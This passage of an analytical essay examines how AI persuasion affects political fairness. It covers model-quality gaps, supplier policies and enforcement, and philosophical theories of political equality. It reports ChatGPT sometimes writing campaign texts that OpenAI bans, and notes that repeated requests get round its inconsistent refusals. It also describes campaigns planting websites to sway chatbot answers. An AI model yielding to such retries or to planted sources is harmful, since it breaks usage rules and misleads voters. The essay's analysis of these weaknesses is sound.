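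Everyone in that market had the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest. The company also ran two markets in which each person had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. People with Opus completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The average price was about $20, so people with Haiku lost roughly an eighth of the price on each trade. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was.

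People represented by Haiku, the weaker model, didn't notice their disadvantage. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both parties, people rated deals by Opus 4.05 and deals by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had each model once, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku, a split that could easily be due to chance. If people can't tell that their agent is worse, they have no reason to complain or pay for a better one.

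The users' own approach to bargaining made little difference. Buyers who asked their agents to haggle hard didn't pay less. Sellers who did so got higher prices, but mainly because they had set higher asking prices. In this market, AI nearly erased the difference between tough and gentle bargainers but created one between users of different models.

The experiment was small, and the participants were volunteers from the company that makes the models. Bargaining also isn't pure persuasion, since a buyer who offers more money is changing the deal. The agents were persuading other agents, so the results can't show whether Opus would have the same advantage over Haiku with human listeners.

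### Legal self-help and repeat players

Good writing helps in a legal dispute, as it does in a complaint, but a legal dispute also involves a determined opponent. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that low-income Americans get no help, or not enough, with 92% of their civil legal problems. For someone with no lawyer, a chatbot that explains the rules and drafts a letter could be a large improvement.

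Owens and colleagues analysed 153 accounts on Reddit by people who had used AI for real legal problems. Only a minority described checking the advice, for example by asking several models or posting it for others to criticise. Others may have checked without saying so, and Reddit users aren't typical litigants, but relying on unchecked advice is clearly risky. A lawyer who gives bad advice may be liable for it, whereas a tenant who relies on a court case the AI invented bears the loss alone. The opponent's lawyers are well placed to spot the mistake.

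Even perfect advice would leave much of the inequality in place. In 1974 the legal scholar Marc Galanter argued, in *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead*, that the important division in court is between "repeat players", such as insurers and large landlords, and "one-shotters", such as accident victims and tenants. Repeat players write the contracts that later lead to disputes. They know the court's staff and what usually works there. They can accept losing one case if they do well over a hundred, so they can settle cases likely to set a bad precedent and fight those likely to set a good one. A one-shotter with a serious injury can't take that risk, because there are no later cases to make up for a loss.

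AI gives the one-shotter some of the repeat player's knowledge and drafting skill. It doesn't give a tenant any say over how the lease was written, or any reason to care about precedents. The repeat player can also use AI, and gets more out of it. Imagine a legal AI system that costs $10,000 a year, including a lawyer's time to check its work. A landlord with 500 disputes that year would pay $20 for each, while a tenant with one dispute would pay the full $10,000. The landlord can also learn what works from its records of 500 past disputes.

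Galanter doubted that better lawyers would be enough to help one-shotters, and put more hope in organising them so they could act as repeat players. The same applies to AI. A tenants' union with 500 members could buy the $10,000 system for $20 a member and keep its own records.

### Paid tiers, private training and models anyone can download

A company that sells AI in several tiers can create inequality even among people who all have some form of AI. Freelancer.com offered its letter-writing tool only to workers on its Plus plan, at $8.95 a month, or a more expensive plan. Access to the tool raised a worker's chance of a reply by an estimated 5.2%, although Cui and colleagues regard that result as fragile. The same fee also raised a worker's monthly limit from the six bids allowed to free members to 100, about 17 times as many.

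The tool also affected workers who didn't pay for access. Employers couldn't tell which letters were written with it, so the link between tailoring and replies weakened for all letters, including those written without it. A free member who spent ten minutes on a careful letter got much less benefit from that work, even though they couldn't use the tool themselves.

A campaign can easily afford $8.95 a month, and the price of a better model matters less than its effect. In experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, ten times more computing power in training added 1.6 points to a model's persuasive effect. A small difference in quality matters most when the winner takes nearly everything. If two sides hold equally many conversations, one with a model that shifts opinions by 13 points and the other with a model that shifts them by 11.4, the side with the weaker model still gets 47% of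 the success with *r* at 1. With *r* at 5, which makes the contest much more decisive, it would get 34%.

Private post-training is harder to match than a subscription, because the method that worked in the same experiments needed 56,283 conversations as training data. Chen and colleagues calculated that a conversation with a paid participant costs $2.39, so collecting that many would cost about $135,000. That is more than the movement's whole budget in the example, but less than a seventh of the lobby's. A large campaign might also get the data free from conversations it was already having.

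Owens and colleagues note that the more sophisticated legal models remain largely restricted to legal professionals, so people representing themselves rely on general chatbots. There can be good reasons for this restriction, because lawyers are better able to catch a model's mistakes. But it gives an advantage to people who already have a lawyer, and poorer litigants can't get access to the same tools by saving up for them.

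Open-weight models limit how far any persuader can fall behind the others. *Grahak-Nyay* (2025) describes a chatbot built on an open model to help Indian consumers file complaints. India's national consumer helpline was registering about 108,000 complaints a month. The chatbot's developers gave the model a small collection of up-to-date information to draw on. A charity can build such a tool without a supplier's permission, and anyone who pays to train an open model for persuasion can publish it for others to use.

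The gap between open and closed models may also be small in ordinary political conversation. Meta and DeepSeek, whose models did about as well as OpenAI's in Lin and colleagues' Canadian experiment, had both released models that anyone could download. A group that can't afford the best model may therefore argue nearly as well as one that can. But open models lower the price of a conversation for the lobby as well as the movement, and in a large electorate the lower price cut the movement's share from a third to an eighth.

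## The power of the companies that build and control the models

Two campaigns can use the same model at the same price and still get unequal help, because the company that built the model decides which positions it will produce arguments for and how good those arguments are. Suppose Daniel, who supports the new road, and Ruth, who opposes it, each use the same AI service to hold conversations with 1,000 voters. The model produces a full case for the road but a hedged one against it, so Daniel gains 50 votes and Ruth gains 40. A right to equal access wouldn't close this gap, because Ruth already has the same access as Daniel.

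Ruth might never find out, either. In Anthropic's bargaining experiment, people with the weaker model thought their deals were as fair as everyone else thought theirs were. Ruth has even less information than they did, since she can't see Daniel's conversations.

Hackenburg and colleagues warn that contests of persuasion could come to depend on access to the most powerful AI instead of on reasoning and skill. Suppliers control that access and have their own political interests. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI developers, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to super PACs and other political groups ahead of the midterms, to elect candidates who would advance the policies they prefer. They don't all prefer the same policies, and AI money funded opposing sides in Alex Bores's New York primary.

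These gifts are not evidence that any supplier has slanted a model. But a slant would be hard for opponents to notice and answer, unlike an ad, and would cost the supplier almost nothing.

### Training

A supplier's influence begins with training. According to Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), the company trains Claude to treat different political viewpoints with equal depth and rigour. Anthropic rewards the model for responses that reflect the company's chosen values, and adds written instructions on neutrality to every conversation on Claude.ai, its consumer app. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes a similar aim for ChatGPT, which should be objective by default and shouldn't hide relevant facts to nudge people in one direction.

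A company could use the same methods to deliberately slant a model. It could also do so by accident, since OpenAI's post-training seems to have made one version of GPT-4o noticeably more persuasive than another.

Suppliers also restrict training on their models' output. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids customers to train an AI model on Claude's output without permission. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) forbid using its models' output to train substitutes for them. A campaign that wanted to train its own persuasive model on thousands of recorded conversations with a leading model might therefore need the supplier's consent.

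### What campaigns may do with the models

OpenAI and Anthropic now have very different rules for campaigns. OpenAI bans political campaigning and lobbying. Its *Political Campaigning Restrictions* define campaigning as making or distributing messages at scale for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. The ban applies to everyone, including private citizens campaigning on an issue such as a road.

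Anthropic used to have a similar ban (Anthropic, *U.S. elections readiness*, 2024). By April 2026, however, the company treated writing campaign material as a legitimate request in its own tests. The policy that took effect on 12 November, nine days after the midterms, focuses on deception. It also ended a blanket ban on personalised vote targeting (Rijo, *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, 2026).

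| Use | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Internal memos, or a speech that a person will give | Allows it | Allows it |
| Mass texts or emails to voters | Bans them, even if a person checks each one | Bans automated ones that hide their AI origin |
| A campaign chatbot that talks to voters | Bans it | Requires it to disclose that it is an AI |
| Choosing which voter gets which message | Bans it | Has no specific ban |
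| Fake supporters or endorsements | Bans them | Bans them |

The chatbot that Defend Our Courts used in Wisconsin would break OpenAI's rules if it ran on an OpenAI model. If it ran on Claude, Anthropic's new policy would allow it as long as it told voters that it was an AI, didn't hide who was behind it and didn't mislead them.

OpenAI says it set its limits to give the public and governments more time to adapt. The Republican strategist Eric Wilson finds them arbitrary, since a campaign may use ChatGPT to work out its policy on early-childhood education but not to write a social media post promoting that policy. Anthropic's rules are easier to defend to a campaigner, but they do little about inequality. They let an honest campaign with a hundred times as much money as its rival send a hundred times as many messages. OpenAI's ban at least limits the number of messages, if the company can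 enforce it.

### Exceptions and suspended accounts

A supplier also decides who can buy its models, at what price and on what terms. OpenAI may let particular partners do things its policies otherwise forbid, after considering the partner, the use and the safeguards. Its example is national security work, not campaigning. Anthropic may likewise agree on different restrictions with some government customers. Exceptions like these can be sensible, but a large organisation with lawyers is much better placed to negotiate one than Ruth is.

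Suppliers can also take access away. Anthropic may slow down, limit or close an account if it suspects a violation. OpenAI lets users appeal, but if a campaign loses its account just before an election, an appeal that succeeds after the vote comes too late to help.

### Answers to voters' own questions

Voters come to chatbots on their own, while campaigns struggle to get their attention. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from a single week. About 0.51% of US conversations on Claude.ai were specifically about elections or voting, and only about one in 10,000 included a request for advice on whom or what to vote for.

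Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that on Election Day the share about elections or voting was more than 5%, roughly ten times as high. An AI's effect on opinion fades within weeks, so a slanted answer would influence the vote most on the day itself.

Most people still wanted information, such as how to register or where candidates stood. Those who asked about judicial races and ballot measures were far more likely to request help comparing the choices or picking one. Voters know little about these contests, so they are easier to persuade.

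Suppose 200,000 people vote on a local ballot measure, 5% of them ask the same chatbot for help, and a slant in its answers moves one in ten of those who ask from one side to the other. That would switch 1,000 votes and change the margin by 2,000. In the earlier example, a campaign that texted 100,000 voters won 35. The company supplying the chatbot wouldn't have to text anyone, and few journalists would be watching a contest that small.

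### What tests of even-handedness miss

Before releasing a model, Anthropic gives it prompts that express views from across the political spectrum and measures how consistently, thoughtfully and impartially the model replies. A model that defended one position at length and gave the opposing one a single sentence would score badly. In April 2026, Anthropic reported scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The company has published its method and data so that others can repeat the test. OpenAI also tests its models for political bias.

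A high score is good evidence of equal effort, but two equally long and polite answers can still differ in how many minds they change. To measure that, researchers would have to ask people their opinions before and after they read the answers. The answers can also differ in accuracy. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims, which a test of tone and thoroughness might not detect.

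An average score also doesn't show which answers were bad. A model that does poorly on 5% of prompts scores 95% whatever those prompts are about. If they are scattered across every subject, the errors may roughly cancel out, but if they all concern the regulation of AI, the model is slanted on the subject in which its maker has the most at stake. A test that compares how a model treats the left and the right could miss this slant if each party is internally divided on AI regulation.

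Local elections are another weak point. Good answers about abortion or taxes are little evidence of how a model will compare two candidates for county judge when it can find only one news article and one campaign website.

When it isn't obvious whether a question has two sides, the supplier of the model also has to decide. A model should clearly give both sides of the argument about the minimum wage, but not about when the polls close. Anthropic's neutrality instructions cover conversations on Claude.ai, but other companies that build products on Claude can write their own instructions.

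### How candidates try to change the answers

Outsiders can influence a chatbot's answers too. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 searched the web for 92% and 95% of prompts about the midterms, so their answers about a candidate depend partly on what other people have published. Run for Something, which recruits liberal-leaning candidates, has already built a system to help candidates take advantage of this.

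The simplest method is to put clear, dated policy statements on a website, which a candidate can do in an afternoon. This probably helps a school board candidate more than a senator, because a chatbot can find little else about the school board candidate.

A rich campaign can pay someone to ask several chatbots hundreds of questions every week, find the unflattering answers and publish material that might change them. An incumbent also starts with years of news coverage, which a newcomer can't buy.

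A dishonest campaign can go further and create a dozen websites that seem to confirm one another. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) reports that state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms had used Claude to run fake accounts and fabricated news sites. The new policy explicitly forbids planting disguised material in the sources that search engines and AI systems draw on. That may stop people from building such sites with Claude, but they can still build them with other tools, and Claude may then draw on those sites in its answers.

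### Whom an unevenly enforced ban favours

OpenAI's ban on campaigning can limit the amount of AI persuasion only if campaigns obey it. In September 2026, The Washington Post found that 39 candidates for Congress had reported paying for an OpenAI subscription, according to Slashdot's *How US Campaigns Are Already Using AI to Try to Sway Voters* (2026). Campaigns may use ChatGPT for research, memos and speeches, but two of the candidates said in their filings that they had used it for advertising, which OpenAI forbids.

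About 30 political action committees and parties had also paid OpenAI. The Republican National Committee spent the most, roughly $9,700. Consultants told the Post that the filings understate how many candidates use AI to write to voters.

The Post also tested ChatGPT itself and concluded that OpenAI enforces its restrictions unevenly. In late July and early August, ChatGPT wrote texts asking mothers to donate to a female veteran running for office, but around the beginning of September it refused the same request. It also wrote an email soliciting donations for a particular candidate, then refused to do so later the same day.

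Enforcement had been weak for years. Engadget's *ChatGPT is easily exploited for political messaging despite OpenAI's policies* describes a 2023 Post test in which ChatGPT immediately wrote a message urging suburban women in their forties to vote for Trump. The Mozilla Foundation needed about five minutes to make personalised campaign ads with an ordinary subscription.

If ChatGPT refuses such requests half the time at random, someone who asks five times has a 97% chance of getting the email. The ban then mainly stops people who accept the first refusal or who read the rules and obey them.

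The movement and the lobby from the earlier example show how much this can matter. The lobby has ten times the money, the movement has volunteers, and AI cuts the price of a conversation from $10 to $1. If success is proportional to the number of conversations, the movement's share depends on who uses AI:

| Who uses AI | Movement's share |
|---|---|
| Neither side | 33% |
| Both sides | 12% |
| Only the lobby | 5% |
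| Only the movement | 58% |

Compared with having no ban, a ban nearly triples the movement's share if both sides obey it, but cuts that share by more than half if only the movement does. An unenforced ban therefore leaves a poor but scrupulous group worse off than having no ban at all.

Both small campaigns and well-known candidates can break the rules. A small campaign may have less to lose if OpenAI closes its account. A well-known candidate risks a scandal, but can leave the work to others. Political consultants told the Post they expected campaigns to pass more AI-made material to super PACs, as they already do with attack ads. This favours candidates who have a super PAC behind them, and super PACs often depend on a few very large donors.

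Selective enforcement can also help the weaker side. Semafor's *OpenAI shut down DC company's pitch to apply ChatGPT to politics* reports that OpenAI objected to one FiscalNote product, which helped well-funded interests send hundreds of millions of messages to elected officials. OpenAI didn't object to another, which coached grassroots groups on their emails. The decision was still up to OpenAI, even if many people would approve of it.

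### If persuasion became cheap for those in power

Suppliers, governments and rich campaigns might all become able to shift public opinion cheaply. Kunievsky (2025) uses an economic model in *Polarization by Design* to study what distribution of opinion they would then want. In the model, a single group in power would often want the public to be evenly divided.

In the model, a governing elite repeatedly chooses between two policies. Its preference can change, because circumstances do: in each period it wants policy 1 with probability π and policy 0 otherwise. It can enact a policy only if a majority supports it, although it may choose either when the public is split exactly in half. Getting its way is worth *H*. It can also pay to move support for policy 1 from *p* to *p′*, so

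*payoff in one period = H (if the elite gets its way) − c(p′ − p)*

The cost *c* is convex, which means that each further percentage point of people costs more to persuade than the last, and persuading nearly everyone is very hard.

For example, suppose the elite values getting its way at $100 million, and moving opinion by *x* points costs *x*²/4 million dollars. Moving it ten points would cost $25 million and moving it twenty would cost $100 million, so the elite wouldn't pay to move opinion more than twenty points for one decision.

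Support for policy 1 is at 40%. The elite wants policy 0 today and already has its majority. But there is an even chance that it will want policy 1 tomorrow, when it would have to raise support to 50%. It can wait, or it can do some of the work now:

| Support after today | Cost today ($m) | Expected cost tomorrow ($m) | Total ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (no change) | 0 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 43% | 2.3 | 6.1 | 8.4 |
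| 45% | 6.3 | 3.1 | 9.4 |
| 50% | 25 | 0 | 25 |

The cheapest choice is about 43%. The elite pays to weaken support for its current policy in case it later changes its mind. When it has to win over a majority, it stops at exactly half, because a bigger majority would cost more now and be harder to reverse later. Kunievsky proves that a single elite never moves opinion away from an even split, over any number of periods.

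Cheaper persuasion speeds this up. If persuasion in the example cost a quarter as much, the elite would be willing to move opinion by up to 40 points for one decision, so it would intervene even when the public was close to agreement.

The calculation changes when Kunievsky adds a second elite that always wants the opposite policy and takes power in the next period. Suppose support for policy 1 is at 60%, and the first elite wants policy 1 now and has a 90% chance of still wanting it in the next period. If the first elite does nothing, the rival can spend $25 million to bring support down to 50% and then choose policy 0.

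If the first elite instead spends $25 million to raise support to 70%, the rival would have to spend $100 million to gain $100 million, so it has no reason to try. The first elite then has a 90% chance of gaining another $100 million. Kunievsky calls such a majority a "semi-lock". It is worth paying for only if opinion is already fairly close to it. Reaching 70% from an even split would cost $100 million, more than the expected return of $90 million.

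As persuasion gets cheaper, the first elite needs a larger majority to deter its rival. At a quarter of the original cost, it would need 90% support. If moving opinion by 50 points cost less than $100 million, even unanimous support wouldn't be enough. In Kunievsky's long simulations, majorities last when persuasion is expensive, but opinion returns to an even split when persuasion is cheap.

In the model, both rivals can persuade at the same cost, but this equal access doesn't stop them from shaping public opinion for their own purposes. A supplier that set the price of persuasion could affect whether majorities last, even without favouring either side.

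The results depend on some strong assumptions:

- **Convex costs.** If every point cost the same, the elite would have no reason to start early, because it would be paying for certain today to avoid a bill that might never come.
- **Uncertain aims.** An AI company that will always want light regulation needs no insurance against changing its mind, so it has no reason to want a divided public.
- **Lasting opinions.** Opinion stays where the last elite left it. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, most of the AI's effect faded within months, so a real elite would have to keep paying for its 70%.
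- **One persuader at a time.** Only the elite in power can move opinion, whereas real campaigns answer each other.

Kunievsky also measures polarisation only by how evenly people are split, so a public mildly divided 50 to 50 counts as more polarised than one in which 70% despise the other 30%. The model is more useful for showing that cheap persuasion can change what powerful people want the public to think than for forecasting.

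### What limits the suppliers

Competition limits what a supplier can do to campaigns. A campaign that can't run a voter chatbot on OpenAI's models can try Anthropic's. If one company's model argued badly for conservatives, a rival could win the business of conservative campaigns. A large campaign could discover the problem by testing several models on voters, but a small one would have to guess.

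Buyers may concentrate their spending on one company, however. *Congress spends 88% of its AI budget on ChatGPT* (Stan, 2026) uses House records to calculate that 88% of visible AI spending went to OpenAI's chatbot. Democrats spent the most, although they were the most vocal sceptics of AI.

Open-weight models protect campaigns better, because nobody can withdraw a downloaded copy. They may also argue nearly as well as closed models. But a downloaded model keeps whatever slant its maker trained into it until somebody notices and retrains it, and open models do little for voters who stick with their usual chatbot.

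Those voters depend more on the supplier's concern for its reputation. A company caught slanting its answers could lose customers, and the slant might also stop working, since ChatGPT changed fewer minds when people thought it was politically biased. These risks should deter a crude slant that anyone can show in a screenshot, but they do much less to deter a small one, which might appear only in the average of thousands of conversations that nobody outside the company can read.

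People can also switch to another chatbot, but they need a reason to. A careful voter could ask two chatbots the same question and look into any disagreement. That wouldn't help if both companies wanted the same result from the vote, as they might on a ballot measure to block new data centres.

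## Why unequal power to persuade might be unfair

It is harder to say what is wrong with unequal persuasive power when everyone behaves well than when a company secretly slants its model or a campaign breaks a rule that its rival obeys. Suppose the town is about to vote on the new road, which Daniel's group supports and Ruth's group opposes. Each group has 500 members and will hold written conversations with the same 1,000 undecided voters. One of Daniel's members, a rich builder, buys his group an AI advocate that shifts voters by 13 points. Ruth's group can only afford one that shifts them by 5. Both advocates tell the truth and say that they are AI.

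If the two effects partly cancel out, the average voter ends up 8 points closer to Daniel's side, even though the groups have equal support and reach. Some philosophers would call this unfair to Ruth's group, some would worry more about the voters, and others would see nothing wrong with it.

### Rawls and the fair value of political liberties

The philosopher John Rawls distinguished between having a liberty and being able to use it. Ruth and the builder have the same right to campaign, but it is worth more to someone with money. Rawls accepted this inequality for most liberties, as long as the economy left the poorest people with as much as possible. He made an exception for the political liberties, such as the rights to vote and to stand for office. He argued that these must have "fair value", meaning that everyone, rich or poor, should have a roughly equal chance to hold office and influence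 political decisions.

One of Rawls's reasons was that some people's political influence can reduce other people's. A rich congregation can build a cathedral without stopping a poor one from praying, but if rich people dominate the debate about a law, everyone else has less say in it. Political decisions also set the rules for the rest of society, including those that affect who gets rich. David Estlund points out in *Political Quality* (2000) that this made Rawls stricter about politics than about income. Rawls accepted that some people could be richer than others if the poorest benefited, but he didn't accept unequal political influence on the same grounds.

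Rawls's principle is usually taken to mean that people with similar talent and motivation should have similar chances of influence. If Ruth and Daniel are equally able and work equally hard, Daniel has the better advocate only because of the builder's money, so the contest is unfair.

But suppose neither group has AI, and Ruth is a brilliant speaker who shifts listeners by 8 points while Daniel shifts them by 5. Rawls's principle allows this because Ruth's advantage comes from talent. If the builder then buys an AI that shifts listeners by 13 points, the contest becomes unfair, even though the voters are in much the same position, with one side still arguing better than the other.

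The distinction between talent and money was easier to maintain when eloquence was hard to buy, though Athenians could hire speechwriters and expensive schools have long sold some eloquence to the children of the rich. AI makes eloquence about as easy to buy as advertising, so anyone who follows Rawls has to decide what to do about it. If the town bans AI advocates, Ruth's talent gives her the advantage, but if it gives both groups the same excellent AI, her talent counts for little. Both policies seem to satisfy the principle, but they could produce different winners. This is awkward because Rawls also thought that nobody deserves to be born talented.

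### Equal opportunity for influence

Most philosophers who care about political equality want people to have an equal opportunity for influence, whether or not they use it. Daniel Wodak (2024), in *What Is the Point of Political Equality?*, calls this the orthodox view and quotes an argument for it from Harry Brighouse. In Brighouse's example, Julian loves politics, while Sandy would rather work on his psychic talents. If Julian ends up with more influence, Sandy has no complaint, because he could have had as much.

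Brighouse measures opportunity as the probability that a person would get their way if everyone took part in politics and we knew nothing about what anyone else wanted. By that measure, the builder has bought Daniel an advantage, because someone who knew which side had the better advocate, but nothing about the voters' opinions, would think Daniel more likely to win.

Supporters of equal opportunity differ over what has to be equal. Estlund quotes several, including Joshua Cohen and Brighouse. Cohen describes an ideal discussion in which existing power and resources don't affect people's chances to contribute. Brighouse wants to insulate politics from differences in income and wealth. Jack Knight and James Johnson also care about people's ability to argue. *Democracy and individual capacities* (2013) quotes them as requiring that each citizen "be able to advance arguments that others might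 find persuasive".

Banning the builder's AI would keep the builder's money from influencing the vote, which might satisfy Brighouse. But if Ruth's members left school at 15 and have never argued a case in public, they would still be at a disadvantage, which Knight and Johnson would want to remedy. Until recently, remedying it would have taken years of education, but a good AI advocate can be ready in an afternoon.

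It isn't clear that the AI would solve the problem, though. A woman who sends an AI to argue for her gains influence without getting better at arguing, so if a neighbour questions her in the street, she has no more to say than before. An AI that coached her would come closer to what Knight and Johnson want, but coaching may add much less persuasive power, as it did for the elite debaters.

Wodak argues that equal opportunity isn't enough. In 1962, Australia gave its First Nations citizens the right to vote in federal elections, but until 1983 it exempted them from the legal duty to vote that applied to everyone else. Legislators wanted to avoid international embarrassment, but they also worried about a backlash if Aboriginal voters seemed to affect the result. Overall turnout was about 95%, and many accounts put First Nations turnout significantly lower. First Nations citizens had as much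 opportunity to vote as anyone else but less influence, and Wodak thinks this made them less politically equal. On his view, political equality depends on the state treating citizens as equal coauthors of the law.

A town could do something similar with AI by giving both groups a right to the same advocate, but setting it up automatically for Daniel's members and requiring Ruth's members to apply. Ruth's members would have nearly the same opportunity as Daniel's but probably much less influence. The builder's purchase is different, because the town did nothing to cause it. Wodak accepts that some people will have more influence outside the polling booth because they are more passionate or persuasive, and asks less of the state there.

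### Social rank and ways of speaking

The philosopher Niko Kolodny objects to unequal influence because it can put some people above others. A servant with a kind master may have everything he needs, but he still has a superior. Citizens have to obey laws they didn't individually choose, and Kolodny argues that they can obey them as social equals only if they all have the same opportunity to influence those laws. Justin Pottle's *Democratic Equality Beyond Deliberation* (2024) cites Kolodny for the idea that people's influence may depend on the quality of their arguments but should not depend on their money or other people's prejudices.

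The builder's advocate is hard to classify, because the builder used money to buy better arguments. If we share Kolodny's concern about rank, how long the advantage lasts should matter. Ruth can lose one vote about a road without becoming anyone's inferior, but if the same few people can buy the best advocate before every vote, the town has something like a ruling class.

Thomas Christiano also starts from equal status. His *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality* argues that a democratic assembly publicly treats people as equals by giving each of them an equal say. His *Money in Politics* (2012) considers how this ideal can conflict with free expression. According to Michael Bennett's *An Epistemic Argument for an Egalitarian Public Sphere* (2020), *Money in Politics* argues that people have limited attention for politics, so the speech of the rich can drown out everyone else's.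 Much local knowledge then never reaches the public. For instance, Ruth's members might know that the planned route floods every winter but fail to get this across to the voters.

People can also take part in a discussion without anyone taking them seriously. Lynn Sanders argued in *Against Deliberation* (1997) that people who have learned to argue in the expected way, who tend to be white, male and well educated, get more of a hearing whatever they say. Iris Marion Young argued that a preference for calm, orderly reasoning silences people who make their case through emotion or personal stories, as Pottle explains.

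How often this happens is partly an empirical question. *Inequality is Always in the Room* argues that differences in power can survive, and even grow, under apparently equal procedures. But Siu studied discussions that organisers had tried to make more equal, and found no evidence that privileged people dominated them. Good design can apparently prevent much of the problem, but few political arguments take place in such settings.

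AI could help people whose way of speaking counts against them. One of Ruth's members could tell a chatbot how the road would cut her off from her sister, and the chatbot could turn her story into an argument that a planning committee would respect. AI editing similarly helped people complaining to financial companies. Young might still have objected that the committee would be ignoring people who spoke in their own words.

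Pottle thinks the unfairness begins earlier, with the ideas listeners already have. Opponents of the death penalty have won people over by pointing out that courts may execute innocent people. That argument doesn't challenge the belief that guilty people deserve to suffer, and it's harder to persuade people with arguments that do. An AI trained to persuade would presumably learn to use whatever arguments fit its listeners' beliefs. So even if two groups had the same AI, the one with the more familiar case would have an advantage.

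### The objection from natural eloquence

John McGinnis argues in *Neutral Principles* (2016) that equal rights to speak naturally lead to unequal influence, because few people are articulate and only some are rich, famous or employed by universities or the media. If Ruth's group is allowed to benefit from a brilliant speaker or a local celebrity, it seems arbitrary to stop Daniel's group from benefiting from a rich builder.

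Ryan Pevnick's *An Egalitarian Approach to Campaign Finance Reform* makes a similar point about Richard Hasen, a law professor who has argued that voters should have roughly equal political power. If Hasen's book persuaded the country to adopt that principle, he would have had far more influence than most citizens, but surely nothing would have gone wrong. Pevnick concludes that equal influence is too blunt an ideal. He thinks equal opportunity is a better ideal because it lets us object to the influence of great wealth without objecting to Hasen's, though he doubts how far it can succeed.

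Ronald Dworkin rejected equal influence as an ideal. As Wodak explains, Dworkin saw democracy as a way to produce the right sort of results, and didn't think political equality was a separate kind of equality, measured on its own. He was willing to give very poor urban districts extra voting power if this led to more just decisions. If Dworkin was right, we can't judge the builder's AI until we know how it affects the town's decisions. The AI might even do some good if the road would mainly help poor families get to work.

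Wodak replies that the same reasoning could justify giving the rich more power wherever they voted for more egalitarian policies than the poor did. That seems a serious drawback of abandoning equal influence. Dworkin did want to limit campaign spending, however. Estlund cites a 1996 article in which Dworkin argued that voters would lose little from such limits because ads at the time were so repetitive.

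One can accept natural eloquence and still object to the builder's purchase, because talent is probably spread more evenly across opinions than money is. A gifted speaker may be as likely to oppose a road as to support it, so over many votes the advantages should roughly even out, whereas builders mostly support roads. Bennett notes that income and wealth predict people's views on many issues very well, and that a small number of people supply much of the money. The ten largest individual donors gave 6% of all American campaign donations in the 2016 elections. A town can also limit spending without stopping anyone from speaking, but it could hardly equalise eloquence without silencing gifted speakers.

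This answers McGinnis only in part. Richer families can buy more of the education that develops a talent for argument, so natural eloquence also favours the views of the rich to some extent.

### Whether persuasion leaves the listener free

Daniel's group could also say that it took nothing from anyone. The voters read its arguments, thought about them and made up their own minds, and the builder's money didn't buy any votes.

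Pevnick supports part of this defence by distinguishing formal power, such as a citizen's vote or a judge's ruling, from informal power, the ability to get others to use their formal power as one would like. He imagines the media owner Rupert Murdoch offering every candidate free airtime in return for 5,000 votes in the presidential election. Most people would find that much worse than Hasen's proposal, which would let a rich citizen spend 5,000 times as much on elections as many others could. Pevnick argues that this difference would be hard to explain if all political power had to be equal.

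But Pevnick also shows that if we deny that persuasion is power, we can't object to billionaires spending their fortunes on political ads, as long as the ads make serious arguments. If we say instead that persuasion is power and all power must be equal, we have to object to Hasen's persuasive book. It makes more sense to say that persuasion is a form of power that people may hold unequally for some reasons but not for others.

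A contest can also be unfair when its listeners are free to decide for themselves. If only one side in a trial has a lawyer, nobody is forcing the jurors to do anything, but the other side can still complain. Ruth can similarly complain that Daniel's AI made his case sound better than hers for a reason that has nothing to do with the road. She doesn't need to claim that it controlled the voters.

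How much freedom listeners have depends partly on how persuasive AI becomes. If an AI could convert almost anyone, buying it would be much more like buying votes. Today's AI can't do that, since about half of the people who initially opposed a policy still opposed it after AI tried to persuade them.

### Levelling down

The town could make the contest equal by taking away Daniel's advocate, but it would then have two weak advocates instead of a weak one and a strong one. Estlund thinks such equality can lead to worse decisions. A coin toss would give everyone equal influence, yet nobody wants to settle important questions that way. He compares a debate in which one side speaks for 60 minutes and the other for 50 with one in which each side speaks for two minutes. An onlooker would probably learn more from the unequal debate.

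Estlund separates influence, which is a person's share of all the political input, from the amount of input. If Daniel's share rises, Ruth's has to fall, but both of them can increase their input. In one of Estlund's models, each extra unit of input closes a fixed fraction of the gap between the current quality of decisions and perfection. Suppose that without any debate the town would choose correctly half the time, and that each unit closes a tenth of the gap. With *n* units,

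*chance of a correct decision = 1 − 0.5 × 0.9ⁿ*

The chance is 67% if each group supplies two units, and 83% if Ruth's group supplies three and Daniel's supplies seven. The unequal debate is better unless the inequality itself does more than about 15 percentage points of damage.

Estlund thinks inequality does damage, because people who can slant decisions in their own favour often will. For the sake of argument, he grants egalitarians a strict condition he calls the Epistemic Difference Principle ("epistemic" means relating to knowledge). Under this principle, moving away from strict equality can improve decisions only if everyone's input increases.

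The builder's purchase doesn't meet this condition. If both groups started with the weaker AI, only Daniel's group has gained. The purchase might meet the condition if Daniel's group had to pay a surcharge that bought Ruth's group a better AI too. Estlund supports a similar scheme for political spending. He is a leading defender of unequal influence, but his condition means he doesn't have to defend the builder's purchase. He could drop the condition, though, because he suspects it is too generous to equality.

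Pevnick worries that spending limits would deprive voters of useful speech. Bennett quotes a passage from Pevnick's *Does the Egalitarian Rationale for Campaign Finance Reform Succeed?* (2016) about Ross Perot, a billionaire who paid for his own presidential campaigns in the 1990s. People Perot persuaded could vote for him, and everyone else at least heard a different point of view. Pevnick thinks both groups were better off in at least one important way, though he treats this as one consideration among several.

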